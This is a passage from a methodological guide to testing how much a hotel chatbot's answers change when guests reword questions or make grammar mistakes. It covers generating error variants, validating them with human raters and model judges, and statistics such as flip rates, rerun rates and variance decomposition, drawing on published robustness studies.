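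Tan and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 130 altered questions that had caused a model to fail. Native speakers from the United States judged that no human would have written the question in 14% of cases, compared with 6% in a group that anyone could join. Almost half of the implausible examples, across questions and news sentences, had "am" or "been" in place of "is" or "are", so a tester can avoid many of these examples by banning those two changes.

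Tan and colleagues count an altered question as equivalent if people thought it at least "somewhat likely" to have the same meaning, which gives 84% for the native speakers and 93% for the open group. A rewording test needs a stricter standard that counts only "likely" and "highly likely", which lowers the figures to 73% and 70%.

The inserted errors may be plausible without being common, because the program selects whichever endings confuse the model. Tan and colleagues admit that the resulting errors are not distributed like those of real learners. To get a more typical sample, a tester can choose from the same list of endings according to their frequency in a learner corpus.

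### Errors written by a model

A *corruption model* doesn't need the table. Developers train a network on a grammar-correction corpus in reverse, with the corrected sentence as the input and the original as the output. The errors it inserts can depend on the whole sentence. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, added an input tag that specifies which ERRANT error type to produce.

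One example sentence is "I'm learning a lot and the students are very friendly." A model without tags returned it unchanged as its best guess. With tags, the results included "I learning a lot", "the student are" and "very friendship". But the tag for adverbs produced "so friendly", the tag for nouns changed "a lot" to "many things", and the tag for determiners removed "the" before "students". Those three versions are correct English, while the other seven tagged versions contain a visible error. A corruption model copies the editors' changes in its training data, including changes of style, so its output needs the same checks as output from a table.

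Researchers now often ask a large language model for errors instead, which lets them imitate particular groups of people. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers asked a model to spell like a beginner whose first language is Polish. The model rewrote "Translate the following line from English to Chinese" as "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". The spelling is recognizably Polish, but half of the words are wrong, so it reads more like a caricature than a typical learner's message. For simplified phrasing, the researchers had the model write ten candidates for each prompt and level of English, and discarded the implausible ones by hand.

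Real examples can make the imitation more accurate. *RILEC* (2026), a study of mistakes typical of Russian speakers, gave language models ten sentences containing such mistakes and asked for new sentences that kept them. An expert examined 40 sentences from each of three models and counted a sentence as a success only if it had the same type of error as its source. *RILEC* chose Claude 2 on this basis and had it write 800 examples. All three models are now very old, and current ones should follow the instruction better.

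Inserting a supposed error can still produce a sentence with nothing wrong in it. The instructions for contributors to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, recommend language models as a source of ideas, but warn that the errors they suggest are often acceptable usage. Contributors have to check each one against an authoritative source and make sure that it is still an error, because authorities sometimes come to accept a form they used to reject.

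For the hotel, a sensible request would give the model a correct seed and several examples of one error type from W&I, and ask it to insert one error of that type and change nothing else. The tester can then run ERRANT with the variant as the original text and the seed as its correction. If ERRANT finds one edit of the requested type, the model has probably followed the request. If it finds no edits or more than one, the tester can discard the variant without reading it. The tester should set the number of variants for each error type according to that type's share of errors in the corpus, because a model left to choose may keep producing the same few textbook mistakes.

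## Checking that the altered inputs are valid

Every method of making variants produces some that call for a different reply than the original input does. Unless the tester finds these first, the test will count correct replies to them as errors. Software can do much of the checking, but people have to establish how reliable the software is.

1. Write down the criterion. For the hotel it might read: "A variant is valid if a receptionist who knows our terms would give both guests the same information."
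2. Draw a random sample of variants from each method separately, since word replacement, paraphrasing models and inserted errors go wrong in different ways and at different rates.
3. Have two people judge each variant in the sample without seeing the chatbot's replies, and a third person settle disagreements.
4. Calculate the share of invalid variants for each method, with an interval.
5. Filter the full set if that share is too high, and correct the final result for the invalid variants that remain.

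### What to ask the raters

Asking people how similar two sentences are does not work well, because they may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*). The hotel's questions about cancelling and changing a booking would probably be rated similar for this reason. Morris and colleagues instead ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. But a sentence can reach that average even when one rater has a sound objection. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 average 4, and the person who gave the 2 may be the only one who noticed a missing condition.

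*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes each level of its scale in words. At level 3, the key information is the same but the details differ. At level 4, the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural, and at level 5, both sentences are also well-formed. A rewording test should accept only levels 4 and 5. Level 3 is too loose because a detail such as "without a fee" can change which reply is correct, but accepting only level 5 would exclude every input with an inserted grammar mistake.

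It is simpler to ask about meaning and language separately, with three yes-or-no questions.

| Variant of "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" | Same correct reply? | Natural, correct English? | Would a real guest write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible to call off my reservation free of charge? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can I cancelling my booking without fee? | yes | no | yes |
| Is the cancellation of a booking of mine something for which no fee is levied? | yes | no | no |
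| Can I change my booking without a fee? | no | yes | yes |

Only the first question determines whether a variant is valid, and raters need to see the hotel's terms to answer it. A variant with an inserted mistake is meant to fail the second question but should pass the other two. The third question matters when the hotel wants to know how often its guests get wrong information.

Separate questions also show what raters disagree about. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases by two language models for realism, meaning and obedience to the instruction. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

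κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.76 and 0.92 for changes of preposition, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. A tester who records only an overall verdict can't distinguish such quibbles from real changes of meaning.

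Raters can agree that a variant is bad, so high agreement does not show that the variants are valid. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reworded instructions for models that grade other models' work. Three people rated whether each pair of instructions required the same task. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.78), but the average rating was 76 out of 100, or about 4 on a five-point scale. An average does not show how many of the rewordings are usable, so the tester should also report the share of variants that pass.

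### How many variants to judge

If a share i of the variants is invalid, the chance that a random sample of n contains no invalid ones is (1 − i)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for i when the raters reject nothing:

i = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 35, the limit is 8.2%, so about one variant in twelve could be invalid even if none of the 35 checked are rejected. The tester needs 59 variants without a rejection to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

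If the raters reject 20 variants out of 200, the best estimate of the share that is invalid is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. The sample should include many different seeds, because variants of one seed often share a fault. The tester should also assess each method separately, because 200 harmless grammar mistakes don't show whether the paraphrases are valid.

### Why embedding similarity is not enough

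Many researchers cite high embedding similarity as evidence that their variants are valid. In their 2018 study, Niu and Bansal measured this similarity for each kind of alteration and for both of their Ubuntu dialogue systems, by comparing the average word embedding of the original input with that of the altered input.

| Alteration | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| *Meant to keep the meaning* | | |
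| Neighbouring words swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPDB paraphrases | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grammar errors | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrases by a trained network | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Common words removed | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| *Meant to change the meaning* | | |
| Negation added | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No threshold separates valid inputs from invalid ones. Any threshold low enough to accept the PPDB paraphrases would also accept typical inputs with an added "not" or an antonym, and a threshold of 0.95 would reject most of the network's paraphrases. Inputs with swapped words score 1.00 because an average does not depend on word order, so "the guest owes the hotel" and "the hotel owes the guest" would get a perfect score.

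A simplified calculation shows where the high scores come from. Suppose that all word embeddings have the same length and that different words have a cosine similarity of 0. If two sentences have n and m different words and share s of them, their similarity is s / √(nm). Replacing one word in an eight-word sentence then gives 7/8, or 0.88, and replacing one in a 25-word sentence gives 0.96, whatever the new word means. The "call off" question has eleven words and shares only "my" with the seed, so it scores 1/√88, or 0.11. Real embeddings raise that score because "booking" and "reservation" have similar embeddings, but "cancel" and "change" do too, so swapping those also scores higher than in this calculation.

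Newer sentence embeddings account for word order but still readily give high similarity scores. *VWEN* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese paraphrasing model, reports that one such embedding scored genuine paraphrases between 0.95 and 0.99 and could not separate them from near-copies. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the instructions that human raters scored at 76 out of 100 had an average similarity of 0.93.

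Testers who still want to use the score should also calculate it for inputs with deliberately different meanings. If these inputs score as high as the variants, the score can't detect invalid variants.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The tester can run it from the original to the variant and back, and keep the variant only if both probabilities are high. This can catch paraphrases that lose content. For example, "I want to cancel without a fee" entails "I want to cancel", but not the reverse, so a paraphrase that drops "without a fee" should fail in one direction. The method suits questions less well because they are neither true nor false.

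*VWEN* requires an entailment probability of at least 0.80 in both directions. But when the entailment model found a change of meaning in both directions, it was wrong about half the time, so such a filter may throw away many good variants.

Chataigner and colleagues tried simpler tools, including embedding similarity, grammatical rules and a measure of how predictable the sentence was, and tuned the thresholds to match the human judgments as closely as possible. Among the paraphrases that passed the filter, people had accepted 93% of those that used a formal style, but only 67% of those that used synonyms and 43% of those that switched between active and passive. The rejected paraphrases were not all invalid, because people could also reject a paraphrase for sounding unnatural or making the wrong kind of change.

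Language-model judges are more flexible because they can follow a written criterion. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined one with an entailment model. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases of test questions, and a program discarded those that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions had the same meaning, and the entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. The word-sharing rule is only suitable for whole-sentence paraphrases, because it would discard every one-word replacement in the hotel's eight-word question and most of the inserted grammar mistakes.

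Five people judged whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filter on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and 94.6% and 92.4% from two sets of mathematics problems. These pairs seem to have already passed the filter. If so, the figures are the share of accepted paraphrases that are valid. The figures do not measure how many valid paraphrases the filter rejected. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement on 1,072 pairs, but its pair counts for three question sets exactly match those of Faghih and colleagues, so these results probably come from the same annotation and are not independent support.

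Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter check on the mathematics set with 92.4% agreement. GPT-5 had to accept each paraphrase as well, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across all the wordings.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
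| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

With a stricter filter, the two stronger models lost between a third and a half of their apparent instability, though the drop for GPT-4.1 was only about ten questions and may partly be chance. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter's strictness, but this is true only of the weaker models. The results suggest that a filter strict enough for testing a weak model may be too lenient for a strong one.

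A second judge can also measure the first one's errors. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored paraphrases for faithfulness, and GPT-5-mini then rescored all of them, including the rejects. The share of accepted paraphrases that the second judge rejects estimates how many the first judge wrongly accepted, while the share of rejected paraphrases that it accepts shows whether the first judge was too strict. Both estimates miss the mistakes that both judges make, so people still need to check a sample.

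The definition of a correct verdict also matters when testing a judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested a small language model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent. Sentences rated 4 are very similar but may have minor differences, so a judge could do well on this test and still accept variants that need a different reply.

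### How Brittlebench validated its alterations

Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench study includes one of the more thorough checks. They counted an alteration as preserving the meaning if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained all the information needed to answer it. They checked the four alterations they thought most likely to do damage: typing errors, deleting common words, merging words and splitting words.

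Three experts judged 35 samples for each combination of six question sets and four alterations, or 840 in all. They decided whether crucial information had changed or gone missing. If so, they recorded whether the problem was in a negation or logical word, a mathematical expression, or a scientific constant or keyword. The experts agreed in 89.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71.

GPT-5 then followed the same procedure for 100 samples of each combination, 2,400 in total, and found five failures. Romanou and colleagues therefore report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information. In such failures, the alteration had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word such as "of" that related two quantities.

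The 0.2% figure covers only the four word-level alterations, not the paraphrases or the alterations that add text around the question. It also comes from GPT-5, and the experts were probably stricter. GPT-5 agreed with them in 94.0% of cases. If it accepted nearly everything in their sample too, the experts must have rejected almost all of the other 6%. The share of invalid variants by the experts' standard may therefore be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. Romanou and colleagues do not report how many samples the experts rejected.

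They also report an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between the original and altered questions, excluding paraphrases. This adds little support because they don't compare it with the similarity for questions whose meaning had changed.

In a separate check, three AI experts rated the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. When nearly all ratings are high, it is hard to tell whether raters are paying attention, so Romanou and colleagues mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the total. This is worth doing in other tests too. The experts gave the same rating in 90.2% of cases, and a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more was 0.78. If that kappa includes the bad paraphrases, they raise it, because they are easy to agree on.

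GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases it had generated. It matched the experts' rounded average in 83.3% of cases, but the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.45. It was evidently less good at identifying the weaker paraphrases, which is the main purpose of a filter. The other alterations were judged on whether the expected answer stayed the same, but the paraphrases were rated for quality, so a fluent paraphrase that drops one condition might still get a 4.

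### What people found when they rechecked earlier tests

Careful validation became common only after several studies showed how bad unchecked inputs could be. In this research, an *attack* is a search for inputs that make a model fail. For many early attacks on language software, there was little evidence that the altered inputs kept their original meaning.

Michel and colleagues examined attacks that replaced words in French, German and Czech sentences to mislead translation systems. One attack turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?"), so a bad translation would not be the system's fault. The researchers proposed adding two numbers, the similarity of the altered sentence to the original and the proportion of its quality that the translation lost. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged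 the input.

For one system that translated from Czech, unrestricted replacement scored 0.96, and replacement by words with similar embeddings scored 0.93. Scores below 1 mean that both attacks damaged the input more than the translation. Swapping letters inside words scored 1.07 and was the only method that consistently exceeded 1. These scores are rough, because the similarity measure counted shared sequences of letters and correlated only 0.59 with human ratings of the altered French sentences.

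Morris and colleagues rechecked two well-known attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms. One had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People gave the two attacks average ratings of 3.28 and 2.70 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the researchers required. A grammar checker found that 50% of one attack's examples and 32% of the other's had more errors than the originals.

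Morris and colleagues then made the first attack stricter by adding the grammar checker and raising the required cosine similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They chose these thresholds after asking people which ones preserved the meaning. On three sets of reviews, the average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 14%, from 93% to 5% and from 87% to 11%, because the stricter checks ruled out many of the replacements that had fooled the model.

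### Discounting an attack by its share of correct inputs

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, turned this concern into a score. They tested six systems that check claims against Wikipedia. For an attack a with a share c_a of correct inputs,

potency(a) = c_a × (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} (1 − f(s, a)),

where S is the set of systems and f(s, a) is system s's score on the attack's inputs, from 0 to 1. The attack's average success thus counts only in proportion to its correct inputs. Thorne and colleagues estimated c_a by checking about 100 inputs per attack.

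| Inputs | Success before discount | Correct | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases using a dictionary and translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

After the discount for incorrect inputs, the paraphrases ranked last of all the methods, below even the unaltered claims, although they had looked like the strongest attack before it. With 100 inputs checked, the share of correct ones could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 44%, but the potency would be below 30% even at 44%.

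A companion score, *resilience*, rates the systems. It is a system's average score over all the attacks, with more weight for attacks that have more correct inputs. Nonsensical claims therefore don't lower a system's resilience much.

Thorne and colleagues required correct inputs to be grammatical, so a tester studying grammar mistakes would have to change that definition. Potency also assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect inputs, which is usually false. About 66% of the paraphrases were incorrect and the overall failure rate was also about 66%, so every failure could have come from an incorrect input. In that case, the attack would have revealed no weakness.

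### Correcting the rate of changed replies

A better correction allows for different rates on valid and invalid variants. Let r be the share of replies that changed in the whole test, i the share of invalid variants, d the share of replies to invalid variants that changed, and v the share of replies to valid variants that changed. Then

r = (1 − i)v + i·d, so v = (r − i·d) / (1 − i).

Suppose 30% of all replies changed. Suppose also that 10% of the variants are invalid, and that 90% of these got a changed reply. Out of 1,000 variants, 300 got a changed reply, and 90 of those were invalid. That leaves 210 of the 900 valid variants, or 23.3%. These 210 genuine failures are 21% of all variants, whereas Potency's simple discount would have given 27%.

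The tester can estimate d from the chatbot's replies to the variants that the raters rejected. A good chatbot should have a high d, because its reply should change when the question changes. Uncertainty in i also makes the corrected rate uncertain. If the raters rejected 20 of 200 variants, the interval for i is 7% to 15%, which gives a corrected rate of about 19% to 26% before allowing for errors in r and d.

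The correction fails for chatbots whose replies rarely change. If only 5% of replies changed and 5% of the variants are invalid, the same value of d gives a corrected rate of 0.5%. If 6% are invalid, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible, so the estimates are too rough. For these chatbots, people should judge the validity of every variant that changed the reply, mixed with some that did not, so that they can't guess what the tester expects.

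### What strict filters remove

A strict filter reduces the need for correction but can bias the test in the chatbot's favour. Filters that use entailment models, similarity scores or cautious judges are more likely to accept variants close to the seed, so the variants that remain are often the mildest, which the chatbot is most likely to handle well. In the stricter attack by Morris and colleagues, for example, the share of words replaced in one set of reviews fell from 18.9% to 11.1%. Some of the fall in the attack's success may therefore be due to making smaller changes rather than to removing invalid ones.

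Suppose a tester has 60 light rewordings and 40 heavy ones, all valid. The chatbot fails on 5% of the light ones and 25% of the heavy ones, or 13% overall. A filter that accepts 95% of the light rewordings but only half of the heavy ones leaves 57 light and 20 heavy. The measured failure rate falls to 10.2%, although the chatbot is the same and the filter removed only valid rewordings.

Faghih and colleagues acknowledge this effect and call their results a lower bound on how unstable the models are. But invalid paraphrases that get past the filter raise the measured instability, so the true figure could still be lower than theirs, particularly for strong models.

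When none of a sentence's paraphrases passed the validity check, Chataigner and colleagues used the original sentence instead. This keeps the number of inputs constant but includes unchanged inputs in the results. If a fifth of the inputs were unchanged, a true rate of 10% among the altered inputs would appear as 8%. Leaving the unchanged inputs out of the calculation and reporting how many there were avoids this problem.

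The tester should have people judge a sample of the rejects and put any valid ones back. It also helps to record the filter's acceptance rate separately for light and heavy rewordings, so that each surviving variant can be weighted by the inverse of its group's rate. In the example, the 20 heavy rewordings would count double and the 57 light ones slightly more than once, which brings the failure rate back to 13%. This works only if the surviving heavy rewordings are about as difficult as the rejected ones, which the tester can check in the sample of rejects.

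## Running the test and scoring the replies

A changed reply is evidence of over-sensitivity only if nothing but the wording of the input changed. The tester therefore has to send seeds and variants to the chatbot under the same conditions, and measure how often its replies to an identical input differ.

### Equal conditions

Every input should go to the same version of the chatbot, with the same settings, conversation history and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which guests do not see). Each input needs a fresh session, because a chatbot that has just answered the seed may repeat that reply for the variant. It is best to mix seeds and variants and send them all on the same day, in case the supplier updates the model overnight. If the chatbot looks up room availability, it should use a frozen copy of the data, so that a room selling out during the test isn't mistaken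 for an effect of wording.

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options also need to stay constant. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept them in their original order so that only the question's wording changed. Scoring should be consistent too. Faghih and colleagues used the same grading criteria for every wording of a question and cleaned up the replies in the same way.

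Most chatbots choose words partly at random, and a number called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable next word, so identical inputs should get identical replies, but in practice they may not. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points because of the computing infrastructure alone. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic settings instead of measuring a rerun rate, so some of the changes they attribute to wording may be chance. Temperature zero is also the wrong setting for testing a chatbot that runs at 0.7, because it hides variation that guests will see. The tester should keep the chatbot's normal settings and send every input at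 least twice.

Two runs are enough to estimate a rerun rate over many questions, but a test with few prompts needs far more runs. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on the novelty of the alien creatures they invent, collected ten replies per model for each of five rewordings of its prompt. Few pairs of wordings produced model rankings similar enough to meet its criterion, and the paper says chance may be partly responsible. Repeated runs can also show that an effect is real. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each task. A concise request for several approaches made the agents reason 3.0 times as much, and a verbose one 6.7 times as much. In a separate set of repeated runs, the effect did not reverse for any prompt confirmed to cause waste.

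### Conversations of several turns

In a longer conversation, the simplest choice is to alter the guest's last message. The tester records the conversation up to that point, sends the same history once with the seed and once with the variant, and compares the two replies.

Altering an earlier message is harder. Suppose a guest asks about cancelling, the chatbot asks for the arrival date, and the guest gives it. If the tester alters the first message and replays everything after it, including the chatbot's recorded question, only the final reply is new. This makes the replies easy to compare, but the recorded question was a response to the original wording, which the chatbot understood. Seeing that question may help the chatbot recover from a variant it would otherwise have misunderstood, so the test would underestimate over-sensitivity.

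The alternative is to let the chatbot write all its replies afresh. This is closer to what guests experience, but the recorded messages may no longer fit. For example, the chatbot may ask for a booking number when the guest's next recorded message is "14 June". A language model can play the guest and respond to whatever the chatbot writes, though its messages will vary too. Small differences also accumulate over a conversation. If each of five replies has a 4% chance of taking the conversation in a different direction, 18% of conversations will diverge even with identical wording. The rerun rate must therefore come from whole conversations, including the simulated guest.

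A sensible plan is to test mostly last messages with a fixed history, and to run a smaller number of complete conversations to see whether guests still get what they came for.

### Deciding whether two replies agree

Suppose the chatbot tells one guest, "Yes, you can cancel free of charge until 48 hours before arrival." It tells a second guest, "There's no fee as long as you cancel at least two days ahead," and a third, "Yes, you can cancel free of charge until 24 hours before arrival." The first two replies agree, and the third is wrong. But the first and third share 11 of their 12 words, while the first and second share only "you" and "cancel". Any score based on shared words will therefore rate the third reply as closer to the first than the second is. Embedding similarity often misses invalid variants, and would probably miss the wrong number here.

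Checking for key terms works better when the terms contain the answer. The tester can require a reply to include "48 hours" or "two days". Niu and Bansal's 2018 scores use a similar idea, comparing the activities and entities named in two replies. But a wrong reply can also contain the right term, as in "Cancellation is never free, even 48 hours before arrival", and no list will cover every correct phrasing.

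If the guest wants something done, the tester can check whether it happened, for example by confirming in the booking system that the reservation is gone. The result doesn't depend on wording, but the check covers nothing else in the conversation, so a chatbot that cancels the booking but gives the wrong refund date still passes. Many questions, including the one about the fee, involve no action, so this check can't score them.

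A language-model judge can compare the meaning of two replies. The tester should give it each reply with its own question, since a "no" to one wording can mean the same as a "yes" to another, but should not identify the seed question. Judges make mistakes, but if the same judge also compares the reruns, most of its random errors affect both rates and cancel out when the tester subtracts one from the other. Fewer errors cancel if differently worded questions lead to differently worded replies, which are harder to compare. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts on both variants and reruns.

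Scores can depend heavily on which model judges the replies. Messing analysed a safety test in which three language models judged other models' replies. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Using the same judge for seeds and variants removes the effect of overall strictness from the comparison, but that judge may still score particular replies differently from other judges. Faghih and colleagues used four judges and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including the two they considered stronger. This makes the labels more reliable, but may remove borderline replies, where wording could matter most.

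Scoring each reply against an answer key shows whether a change was for better or worse. It also allows for questions with several right answers. If guests ask for a good restaurant nearby in two different ways and the chatbot recommends a different one each time, comparing the replies shows only that they differ. Both replies count as correct if the key lists both restaurants.

A key treats all wrong replies alike, which is a weakness. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that accuracy can be the same for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and one that gives a new wrong answer to every wording. Recording refusals separately, as Faghih and colleagues did for factual questions, is helpful because "I don't know" does less harm than a false deadline. It is probably most useful to score replies with a key wherever one exists, and to have a judge look for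 changes among the replies marked wrong.

### Mean change, flip rate and rerun rate

Let a_i be 1 if the reply to seed i is correct and 0 if it is not, and let b_i be the same for its variant. With N seeds,

mean change = (1/N) Σ_i (b_i − a_i),

flip rate = (1/N) Σ_i |b_i − a_i|.

The mean change lets gains cancel losses, but the flip rate counts both. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, with these results:

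| | Variant correct | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed correct | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Seed wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, but the result changes on 110 questions (11%). The chatbot now gets 7.5% of the questions it first answered correctly wrong, and 25% of those it first answered incorrectly right.

Real results can be more extreme. When Faghih and colleagues compared original and most common results, one small model had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA both ways, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. The comparison used three labels, so some of these differences may be between a wrong answer and no answer.

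Flip rates are hard to compare between chatbots with different accuracy. A chatbot that gets 98% of both seeds and variants right can flip on at most 4% of questions, while one that gets 80% right can flip on up to 40%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) deals with a similar problem by dividing the variation between an agent's runs by the largest variation possible at its accuracy.

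Some of the 11% would have flipped without any rewording. If the tester sends the identical inputs again and 4% of the replies change between correct and incorrect, about 7 points can be attributed to the rewording.

The subtraction has an exact justification. Let p be the chance that the reply to a seed is correct and q the chance for its variant. If the runs are independent, the chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the seed differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the variant with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the chance of a flip gives

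p + q − 2pq − (p − p²) − (q − q²) = (p − q)².

The 7 points are therefore the average squared difference between p and q. They could mean that 7% of the questions change from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or that 28% become 50 percentage points more or less likely to get a correct reply, so the tester can't read the figure as the share of questions that wording affects. The formula also requires the tester to rerun both the seeds and the variants. If the rerun rate is 4% for the seeds and 8% for the variants, the average is 6%, which leaves 5 points instead of 7.

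Reruns are too weak a comparison for some purposes. If dropping an article changes more replies than rerunning does, the missing article may be the cause, but changing any other word might have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping a patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the results showed no effect specific to gender. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than reruns, but 12 of those 14 showed no reliable difference from paraphrases of similar size.

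Larger rewrites cause more flips. On one medical question, Yang and colleagues saw the flip rate rise from 6% when they paraphrased 5% of the text to 14% when they paraphrased 60%. So to show that missing articles cause a particular problem, the hotel's tester should compare questions missing one article with valid paraphrases that also change one word.

### Separating difficulty, wording and chance

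The same reasoning extends to any number of wordings. Let m_ij be the chance of a correct reply to wording j of question i, m_i the average of m_ij over that question's wordings, and Y the score of a single reply, 1 if correct and 0 if not. In the appendix to their Brittlebench study, Romanou and colleagues apply the law of total variance twice to split the variance of Y. Under this law, total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups.

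First, treat all possible replies to one wording as a group. The group average is m_ij, and the variance within the group is m_ij(1 − m_ij), so

Var(Y) = Var(m_ij) + mean of m_ij(1 − m_ij).

Then treat all wordings of one question as a group, which splits the first term:

Var(m_ij) = Var(m_i) + mean of (m_ij − m_i)².

Together these give

Var(Y) = Var(m_i) + mean of (m_ij − m_i)² + mean of m_ij(1 − m_ij).

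The three terms measure, in order, item difficulty, wording and run-to-run chance. In the example with 1,000 questions, the seed and its variant are the two wordings. Overall accuracy is 79.5%, so the total variance is 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.163. The wording term is a quarter of the average squared difference, 0.07/4, and the chance term is half the rerun rate, 0.04/2.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
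|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | 0.1255 | 77% |
| Wording | 0.0175 | 11% |
| Run-to-run chance | 0.0200 | 12% |

A tester needs to send each input more than once to produce this table. Suppose two chatbots each get half of all wordings right. The first is either always right or always wrong on a given wording, with no particular pattern across wordings. The second has a 50% chance of being right each time it replies. One run per input gives the same kind of data for both, a random mixture of right and wrong replies. A second run distinguishes them, because the first chatbot repeats all its results and the second repeats only about half.

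With one run in the example, 11% of questions would have one right and one wrong reply. Each of these questions has a variance of 0.25, so together they contribute 0.11 × 0.25 = 0.0275. That is 17% of the total variance, while the true share for wording is 11%. The estimate is too high because it includes half of the chance term. The other half is counted as item difficulty, since two lucky replies make a question look easy.

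Romanou and colleagues used a single run, so they describe their wording term as an upper bound. They divide it by the total variance to get a *brittleness score*. Even with repeated runs, such a score can rise without the chatbot becoming more sensitive to wording. If the tester replaced the easiest and hardest questions with average ones, the item term would shrink and the score would rise.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also decompose the variance in test results. A summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but for different reasons (*New Report*). The models were more consistent on each question about data tables than on each question about logical arguments, but their results varied more between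 table questions than between argument questions.

### The worst of many wordings

A hotel may want to know how many questions its chatbot answers correctly in every wording. With y_ij equal to 1 if the reply to wording j of question i is correct and 0 otherwise,

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_j y_ij.

Faghih and colleagues call this *reliable capability*. They also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and treat it as a sign of what the model knows. This is reasonable for questions that are hard to guess, but not for the hotel's yes-or-no questions, because a chatbot guessing at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

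Worst-case accuracy exaggerates the effect of wording unless the tester allows for chance. Suppose a chatbot is always right on 900 questions and right 80% of the time on another 100, whatever the wording, so its accuracy is 98%. If the tester sends eight wordings of each question, only about 17 of the 100 uncertain questions will get eight correct replies, because 0.8⁸ = 0.17. Worst-case accuracy is therefore about 92%, and the apparent loss of 6 points is due entirely to chance. To find the loss caused by wording, the tester should also send each seed eight times unchanged and compare the two worst-case figures.

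The number of wordings has to be the same in every comparison. With four wordings instead of eight, the same chatbot would score 94%. In one of Faghih and colleagues' checks, a stricter filter reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 4.4. That filter would raise worst-case accuracy even if every paraphrase it removed was valid.

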